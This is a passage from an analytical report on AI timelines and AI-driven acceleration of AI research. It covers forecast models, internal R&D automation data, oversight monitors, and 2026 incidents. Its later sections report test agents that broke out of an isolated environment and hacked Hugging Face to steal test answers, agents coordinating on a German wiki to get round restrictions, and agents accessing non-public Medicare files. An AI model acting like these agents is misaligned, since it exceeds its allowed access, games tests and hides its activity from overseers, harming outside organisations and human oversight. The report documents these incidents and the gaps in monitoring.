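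The three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's preferred inputs, which is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for all three. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader of the latest update noticed that Kokotajlo and Lifland were still not converging, and one of the forecasters replied that this was increasingly causing them "angst".

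### Models with an economy in them

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) model includes the economy. The first of its three modules converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into automated tasks and more AI labour for each of them. The third calculates output, part of which pays for more AI. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to consume and invest to maximize people's total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

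Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, on this model's default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate 50–70% of them. According to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the default run projects world growth of 23% as early as 2027.

The timing depends strongly on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. GATE represents this with a parameter like the $\rho$ in the compute dispute, set to −0.65. Suppose AI does 30% of tasks at no cost, displaced workers move to the remaining 70%, and we ignore capital. If the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output rises by a factor of 1.43. With GATE's parameter, it can rise by a factor of 2.5, because abundant automated work partly compensates for the scarcity of the rest.

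Like the simpler calculation in an earlier section, these results suggest that growth would pass 9% well before AI had automated the 30% of tasks that Kokotajlo had in mind.

But GATE is a poor guide to the growth delay. Its frictions slow the building of chips and other capital, but the automation of tasks depends on the available effective compute, with no allowance for adoption delays such as a hospital taking five years to approve a system. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* also acknowledges that the model assumes software can replace human labour without extra equipment such as robots. By default, the model's planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI investment, a prediction that Epoch AI calls unrealistic. In contrast, leaving out progress in all other technologies biases the model towards slower growth.

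A simulation by RAND, a policy research organisation, gives far lower growth. It compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which safe and aligned AI can replace human workers completely. Annual GDP growth is higher in the second world by 3.8 percentage points on average and by 2.6 at the median. If the first world grew at the usual 3%, the average for the second would be about 7%. Growth might then never pass 9%, and the claim that any point of no return would come before the acceleration would be true but uninteresting, because there would be no acceleration.

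The table compares the intervals from the models and from the judgements attached to them.

| Source | Interval | Estimate | Most important assumption | Does GDP appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, to AI able to do all | Median about 3 years | Extra compute needed to reach 100% | In the potential value of automated tasks |
| Davidson | AI in use for 20% of economic tasks, to more than 95% | About 10 years if aligned | Pace of adoption | Indirectly |
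| Forethought | Progress in the year after AI takes over AI research | About 60% for 3 years or more, 20% for 10 or more | Initial speed-up, then returns and limits | No |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder to superintelligence | Lifland: 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 | Improvement in research taste | No |
| Epoch AI | Start of the simulation to much faster growth | Within 5 years by default | Substitution between tasks | Yes |

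Kokotajlo's order, in which the point of no return comes before GDP growth accelerates, depends on AI capabilities growing fast while the economy adopts them slowly. None of the models combines the two. The models of fast capability growth don't include a slow economy, and the model that includes an economy has almost no delay in adoption. Davidson comes closest, but his ten years for adoption are a personal estimate, not a result of the simulation.

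### Judgements about adoption and danger

Expert surveys are unreliable for estimating an interval of a few years between two AI milestones, because the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for unaided machines to outperform people at every possible task was 2047, while the median date for all human occupations to become fully automatable was 2116. Machines that were better at every task could presumably do every occupation, so two closely related questions produced answers 69 years apart.

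Scott Alexander estimates several intervals in *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Each interval starts with AGI, which he defines as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 50% probability of AGI by 2034. The table shows how many years may then pass before each later event.

| Later event | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
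| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could produce a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander bases his estimate of adoption time on personal computers, which came into use in most jobs about 20 years after they would have been invaluable there. He halves this to about 10 years because AI has spread faster so far. Regulation could slow adoption, but AI could also speed it up by doing much of the work involved, such as connecting itself to a firm's systems and training the staff. He thinks this will outweigh everything else once AI is superintelligent.

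He describes his estimate for the point of no return as a "hand-wavey" combination of the others. He thinks that point probably requires either wide use of superhuman AI or some unknown degree of use of even stronger AI. Wide use would therefore often come first. The main exception is superhumanly persuasive AI, which, before it had spread through the economy, might convince people not to stop it.

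In his single most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s. Growth becomes explosive around 2040, around the same time that people lose the ability to stop a hostile AI.

### What forecasts imply about the order

Alexander's separate estimates for wide use and the point of no return reveal little about which comes first. He gives the same 25th and 50th percentiles for both. These estimates would be almost the same whether the point of no return always came a month before wide use or always came a month after it, but the probability of Kokotajlo's order would be 100% in one case and zero in the other. If the intervals before the two events were unrelated, that probability would be near 50%. They are related, however, because a superintelligence could speed up its own adoption and wide use could make an AI harder to stop.

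Some conclusions do follow from separate forecasts. Alexander gives a 75% chance that AI surpasses the top geniuses within ten years of AGI, and a 50% chance that wide use takes longer than ten years. These add up to 125%, so the chance of both is at least 25%. He also expects that in most futures superhuman AI will arrive before the earlier kind has finished spreading, because the median time to reach superhuman AI is shorter than the median time to wide use. That seems plausible, but it doesn't follow from the medians alone.

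Even if we had a forecast of whether wide use or the point of no return comes first, we would have to adjust it for GDP. GATE's results suggest that growth can accelerate long before AI does half of knowledge work. So if wide use and the point of no return come at the same time, growth has probably already accelerated, unless adoption is slow for most of the period before wide use and then very sudden.

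Few people have put a probability on anything close to Kokotajlo's order of events. In 2023, Davidson did, giving about a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would exist before AI's economic impact, excluding its work in AI research, reached $3 trillion a year. An impact of that size, about 3% of world output, would add only one percentage point a year to growth if it built up over three years, so 9% growth would still be far off.

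The probability that such AI exists before growth reaches 9% should be higher than 15%, because AI can have a much larger impact without pushing growth that high. For example, an impact of $10 trillion built up over five years adds about two percentage points a year to growth. However, Davidson's estimate concerns when dangerous AI first exists, and growth could still accelerate before the point of no return if that point came several years later.

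Davidson called this estimate especially uncertain and gave reasons for not going higher. An impact of $3 trillion requires AI to do only about 6% of cognitive tasks, but he expected AI to be able to do more than 60%, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. Developers would also be trying to make AI useful and to keep it from becoming dangerous. Finally, he thought AI was unlikely to be able to do every cognitive task by 2030, which would leave time for the economic impact to build up. This last reason looks weaker now. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally predicted such AI in 2040, but data on faster progress in compute and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

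The AI Futures forecasts can also be roughly compared with GDP growth projected from AI revenue. In late 2025, leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. On that trend, revenue would reach $0.7 trillion in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder, then $2.8 trillion in mid-2029 and $11 trillion in mid-2030. If all of it were additional output, world growth would be about 5% in the year to mid-2029 and 11% the year after. If superintelligence followed the automated coder by 1 to 1.75 years, it would arrive between mid-2029 and early 2030, before the end of the first full year of growth above 9%.

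This order depends on a small difference between very uncertain numbers. If revenue grew sixfold a year, GDP growth would pass 9% in the year to mid-2029, and superintelligence would arrive at the end of that year or later. AI revenue is also a poor measure of additional output, because some of it replaces spending on other services and customers may gain more than they pay for. The point of no return may come before superintelligence.

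Policy could also affect whether dangerous AI systems arrive before GDP growth accelerates. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with Kokotajlo about *AI 2040: Plan A*, his team's proposal for the United States and China to prevent runaway automation of AI research. In its scenario, GDP growth reaches about 85% by 2032–33, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. His team gives the proposal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. In the interview, Kokotajlo says that AI companies are automating their own jobs first and that it would be much better if they left those jobs until last. Doing so would raise output sooner, and fewer dangerous systems could then arrive before growth accelerates.

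Even if the point of no return comes before GDP growth accelerates, people may get some other warning. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that an AI disaster or near-disaster before that point frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the arrival of COVID. His main reason is that AI is becoming capable faster than it is losing its tendency to make bizarre mistakes. An AI with harmful aims might also act too early to succeed, because its developer would otherwise replace it. But if people are slow to put AI in charge of important systems, it has fewer chances to cause an obvious disaster, and superintelligence may exist in a laboratory before AI runs any of those systems. Slow adoption could therefore delay both faster growth and the accidents that might have warned people.

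## Tests and company records of AI doing AI research

Most of the forecasts above start from an AI that can do all the coding, or all the research, at a leading developer. No developer claims to have one, but by late 2026 AI was doing much of the everyday research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and outside researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

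The evidence comes from tests, company records and benchmark trends. Tests show what AI can do once someone has chosen the goal and how to score the results. Company records show how much work people hand over to AI, though some of that work may contribute little to the next model. Benchmark trends show whether research has sped up, but not why.

### Tests with a fixed goal

METR usually reports a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes 50% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic also reports that time horizons now double about every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend.

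These three models alone don't show an acceleration. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months as it rose from four minutes to an hour and a half in a year, then every four months as it rose to 12 hours. The estimated trend depends heavily on the choice of models and years. We also can't infer much about longer projects from a horizon at 50% success. A project of five such tasks would succeed only about 3% of the time if nobody corrected the errors and the failures were independent.

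The measure has also reached its limit. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the top of the range that METR could measure without new tasks. Testers can distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 60-hour one only with tasks that the weaker model fails and the stronger one completes. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow from 16 hours to 128 hours, or about three working weeks, within a year. Timing skilled people on many tasks of that length is slow and expensive, so the test will be hardest to run when AI starts to manage whole research projects.

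Other tests are closer to AI research itself. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

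The comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52, which depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Developers have already optimised their real training code. If a program uses a chip at half its maximum speed, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

AI can also run a longer investigation if people define the problem. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000, or $22.50 per hour. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem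 and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

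Anthropic chose these moments because the human decision had been poor. In a separate set of 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when the human decision is poor and 20% when it is good, it would beat researchers on most decisions only if more than about two thirds of their decisions were poor. The rise from 51% to 64% still suggests that AI's research judgement is improving, unless it only reflects a bias in the Claude judge toward the style of newer Claude models.

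According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. An AI can measure its progress after every attempt at optimisation, but when debugging it may see no sign of progress until the cause is clear. Anthropic does describe one debugging success, though a single incident can't show how often Claude succeeds at such work. After a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to a single obscure setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days.

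### Work inside the companies

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase. Before February 2025, its share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest, so people typed less than a fifth.

The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

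Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what an eightfold rise in code implies for research. In his example, an engineer used to spend half the day on code and half on other work, such as planning and reading results. If each piece of code still needed the same amount of other work, the engineer could produce only twice as much code, even if AI made coding instantaneous. An eightfold increase means engineers now do much less other work per line, perhaps because AI helps with that too, or because much of the extra code matters less. Kwa's colleagues disagree with some of his assumptions and conclusions.

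Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a broader measure, covering research as well as coding. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic counts Claude as "leading" the work. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

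Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and used its own models to rate the work. The ratings could therefore rise partly because the models doing the rating changed, or because staff described their work differently. Even if the ratings are accurate, AI could lead 26% of the work without producing 26% of the progress. If AI took over 26% of tasks completely, and people spent the time saved on the remaining tasks at the same speed as before, output would rise by only 35%. The true effect could be larger, since AI also speeds up the tasks it shares with people.

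Human attention limits how much Anthropic can gain from more agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal study from October in which agents worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Without the wait, sessions of the same length could do up to five times as much work, assuming the human input made no difference to the result.

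The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising other AI work rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A Russian news report on the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions would take some teams more than half the working week. Anthropic already uses an automated reviewer to check code, and a test on past changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Automated review helps with the bottleneck of reading Claude's output, but it also means that AI checks more of AI's work.

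Less is public about OpenAI. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, describes OpenAI's plan for hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns", followed by a fully automated workforce. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern stage by its own measurements. It defines this stage as AI doing well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

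### How much more productive are researchers?

Estimates of the overall gain come mainly from asking people. The fourfold gain mentioned earlier was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, who compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they could produce without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes work that nobody would have done without AI. For example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Counting that as four years saved would exaggerate the gain, since no one would have spent four years on it.

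The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in later informal polls, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By contrast, METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

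People are poor judges of such gains. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, it objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its own earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. METR considers the twelvefold figure very weak evidence too, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The polls are better evidence that the gain is rising than of how large it is.

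### Has progress sped up?

Capability scores measure progress more directly. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Using data to September 2026, it estimated a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. By this measure, progress sped up around the beginning of 2024, when AI could do little research, and has been steady since. The writer Benjamin Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

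METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) weakens that conclusion with internal data. A small team worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

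The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give a speedup of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their actual ability, which would make the later rise look steeper. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, in which case the data from its models alone is the better guide.

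Unreleased models account for some of the difference from the public trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump with Mythos Preview and no other change in the pace of progress. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. They also explain why estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in that for Claude Haiku 5.5, and then to 1.9 when METR added newer models.

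METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and says that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, or to about 1.2 times using METR's lower figure of 1.3. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, and METR saw only early signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

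METR also lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look unusually fast. But AI may speed up research further as it takes over more of it. METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and has little confidence in this finding.

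The largest problem is that outsiders can't check the work. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on evidence readers can't see. Even the researchers at both organisations who had that evidence were very unsure how to interpret it.

The finding makes it considerably more plausible that research tools speed up the making of better tools, which is the first assumption of the sonic boom. It doesn't establish that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, because a single large rise in research effort would also speed up progress for a while, even below the threshold of about 15% per index point. To distinguish between these explanations, METR would have to check whether the next generation of models speeds up progress again.

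The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one of the internal models in July, another in August to September and a third in September to October. These gaps of a month or two are much shorter than the six-month cycle in the earlier worked example, but the actual length of the development cycle is unknown. A company can train several models in parallel, so the gap between finished models may be much shorter than the time it takes for one model's research to improve another.

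Few forecasters expected a large speed-up this soon. In an August 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave an 8% chance. If scores rise in line with the logarithm of effective compute, METR's best estimate for Anthropic is already about halfway between the old growth rate and triple that rate.

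### Why large gains can leave the trend almost unchanged

The table shows why making researchers 12 times as productive could speed up progress by far less than 12 times. It uses the earlier guess by Ho and Whitfill that computing makes up two thirds of research effort and people one third, and assumes the amount of computing stays the same. Like Forethought, it attributes half of past progress to better software and half to more computing power. Better research speeds up only the software half.

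| Gain in researchers' productivity | Research effort | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.26 times | 1.13 times |
| 4 times | 1.59 times | 1.29 times |
| 12 times | 2.29 times | 1.64 times |

Even if staff are right about the twelvefold gain, progress would be only 1.64 times as fast. METR's estimates attribute a similar speedup, 1.7 times, to AI, but the agreement may be a coincidence because every input is uncertain. The overall pace would rise less if people and computers are harder to substitute for each other than the standard formula assumes, and more if researchers use AI to get more out of each experiment.

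The gain may also fade. Leading developers have had to increase research effort about threefold a year to keep efficiency growing steadily, because ideas get harder to find. A fourfold gain in researchers' productivity, which raises effort by 59%, equals about five months of that growth in effort. If a company's hiring and chip supply fell five months behind, the gain from AI could merely offset the delay, with no acceleration. Efficiency would keep growing faster than the old trend only if AI brought further gains year after year.

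The results of further research effort also depend on how many discoveries are within reach. In an essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a company with 800 staff searching for efficiency gains within existing methods and 200 looking for new approaches. If the 800 have been missing most of the available gains for lack of time, ten times as many automated researchers might speed up efficiency growth tenfold, though Ball thinks this is unlikely. If people have already been finding most of the practical improvements, automation might only double the rate, or raise it by 20%.

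The other 200 researchers could matter more, because AI would let them test unusual ideas much faster. But models rarely come up with such ideas, and the researchers would still compete for computers. A company's staff negotiate over which experiments to run, and Ball expects this to be much harder to automate than coding. Anthropic reports that its staff already produce more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

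Anthropic replies that most progress doesn't need great ideas. New approaches such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, work Claude does well. This is a good argument that AI can speed up the existing kind of progress, but it doesn't show how far that progress can go before it needs another new approach.

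### Indicators that could give warning before GDP

None of these measurements depends on GDP, so any of them could show an acceleration long before the growth statistics do. But most existing data come from benchmarks of what AI can do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmark results may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, or whether people can still supervise it.

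They propose a wider set of measures, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. If a company once spent 30% of its research budget on staff and now spends 10%, AI may have taken over some of the work. But capital's share could also rise because experiments got larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how much goes to experiments and how much to running AI researchers, and no company publishes the second figure.

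Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies for figures that would show what limits research, including how fast algorithmic efficiency grows and how many staff they have by seniority and role (researcher or engineer). Randomly giving some staff access to a more capable model would show how much extra research each improvement in capability produces, which self-reported gains can't show reliably.

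A cheaper method than a large experiment is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expect 10% more progress from doubling researchers alone, 15% from doubling computing power alone and 80% from doubling both, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would achieve little. If they expect 60% more from doubling researchers alone, the same AI researchers could speed up progress considerably. The managers might be wrong, but their answers would address the dispute over experimental compute.

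Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic has proposed that the industry measure AI-led research, oversight and the use of computing power. Anthropic's first figures on oversight come from a monitor that checks its agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people look at about 50 of the most serious. According to Mint, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research in one week in July.

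If the number of agents keeps rising while people still read 50 transcripts a week, people will review a smaller share of the agents' work, even if the monitor performs as well as before. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behavior.

Anyone can observe the price of computing power, so it could provide evidence of algorithmic progress where companies publish nothing. Todd suggests that this price should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip then does more valuable work. However, it would also rise if a chip factory closed or customers suddenly wanted more of the existing AI products, so a price rise alone wouldn't show that algorithms had improved.

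Some companies have also set thresholds for AI research automation in their safety rules. These could trigger stronger precautions before the public sees any change, but only if the company sets them at the right point and admits when it has crossed them. METR reviewed the Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A developer that worked at twice its old pace for two years would gain two extra years of progress without crossing a threshold for full automation.

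Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it, based on her colleagues' report and the text of the policy. When METR published the report, Anthropic had not said whether it had crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a company report on where it stands against the policy. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying they protect commercial secrets and keep other developers from learning how to go faster.

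The details that would best explain an acceleration could also help competitors copy it, which makes it difficult for any early-warning system to obtain them. Companies can give outside investigators access to such details without publishing them, but the investigators still need time. METR dates the start of the faster progress at Anthropic to October 2025 and published its estimate thirteen months later.

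## How long from dangerous capability to harm

Faster research leads to Kokotajlo's scenario only if one of the resulting systems can cause irreversible harm soon after it exists. Nobody can measure this time to no return directly, because no AI has yet caused a catastrophe, and forecasters have hardly studied it. Some shorter intervals are known from the events of 2026, such as how soon a new model attacked another company and how long its developer took to notice. The time to no return had little effect on the order of events in the timing condition given earlier, but it matters much more for how much warning people would get.

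### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI assigns its models risk levels, including High and, above it, Critical. In hacking, a High model can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. A Critical model can attack many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in hacking before it had a model at that level.

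According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High. In April, for the first time, an AI model completed a simulated network attack that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses as a test. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at Critical.

GDP statistics come out slowly by comparison. The United States normally publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, so the seven months from February to September brought first estimates for only two quarters of 2026. If growth had risen from 3% to 5% in January, two quarters of data would not have shown whether the rise would last.

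The dates of the two classifications are only a rough guide to when the abilities appeared. A company may treat a model as High before it is sure the model qualifies, so the first truly High model may have come after February. Critical ability may have existed before September. In July, OpenAI agents running on earlier models found previously unknown flaws and broke into another company's systems without human direction, which comes close to the second definition of Critical. But hundreds of agents were working together with safeguards switched off, so the attack doesn't establish that either of the models involved met the definition on its own.

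Testing also takes time. On 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It told the public the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but took another 25 days to decide that Astra had reached the Critical level. If the time to the point of no return were three weeks, a developer that waited for that decision before acting would have been too late. OpenAI instead delayed parts of Astra's development while the tests continued.

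### The July attack

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in an environment that it had meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the agents guessed Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's later technical report, except for one from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave.

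| Date | Event | Days from start of attack |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 11 June | OpenAI starts training a "highly persistent" research model | 30 before |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI shuts down the service the agents have taken over | 6 before |
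| 7 July | Tests resume | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet | 3 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | 5 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 9 after |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 14 after |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family | 18 after |

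CyberScoop describes the main model in the attack as trained to be highly persistent, so it is probably the model that OpenAI began training on 11 June. If so, it attacked an outside company 30 days after its training began. Willison reports that the agents went from a first foothold to administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face servers in under 13 hours. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 25 seconds.

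The damage was limited, partly because the agents were looking for test answers. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests. It stopped the attack, and OpenAI rebuilt the parts of its own systems that the agents had taken over. With the same access, an AI trying to destroy data could have done much more harm, though even that would have been far from a point of no return.

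If the attack had been a point of no return, the first recognisable sign would have come 46 days earlier. Those days were of little use because the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand what was happening. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another in early July, and that, with hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack. No court has tested the allegation.

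The attack gives a rough measure of response time. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise the agents as its own. It took its first containment measures that day, and stopped all work with the main model five days later. A 14-day response would be fast enough if the time to the point of no return were three weeks, but not if it were ten days.

### From the event to public knowledge

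An incident gives no warning to people who haven't heard of it. Suppose that an event reveals a dangerous capability $W$ days before the point of no return, that some group learns of it after $d$ days, and that the group's remedy takes $a$ days. The group can act in time only if

$$d + a < W.$$

Developers, governments and the public get different amounts of warning and can respond in different ways. A developer can stop a training run within hours but may not want to, while a government, which can order every company to stop, may not hear about the danger until months later. An estimate of warning time therefore has to specify who is warned, just as Kokotajlo's point of no return has to specify who loses influence.

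| Event | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, without the culprit; 21 July, with the culprit | 5 and 10 days |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | 10 September (the Australian government) | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | From May | September | More than 3 months |
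| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | End of July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the incident only in August, at least 44 days after it happened, and the Australian government heard about it at least ten days after that. If the agent's behaviour had shown a capability with a time to no return of three weeks, the government's first warning, 12 weeks after the incident, would have come nine weeks too late.

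The wiki case shows that even public evidence can go unrecognised. According to Fortune (2026), outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the site, and roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators were already deleting the pages in June. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) dates the start of the activity to May, so the evidence was public for months before the researchers explained it in September.

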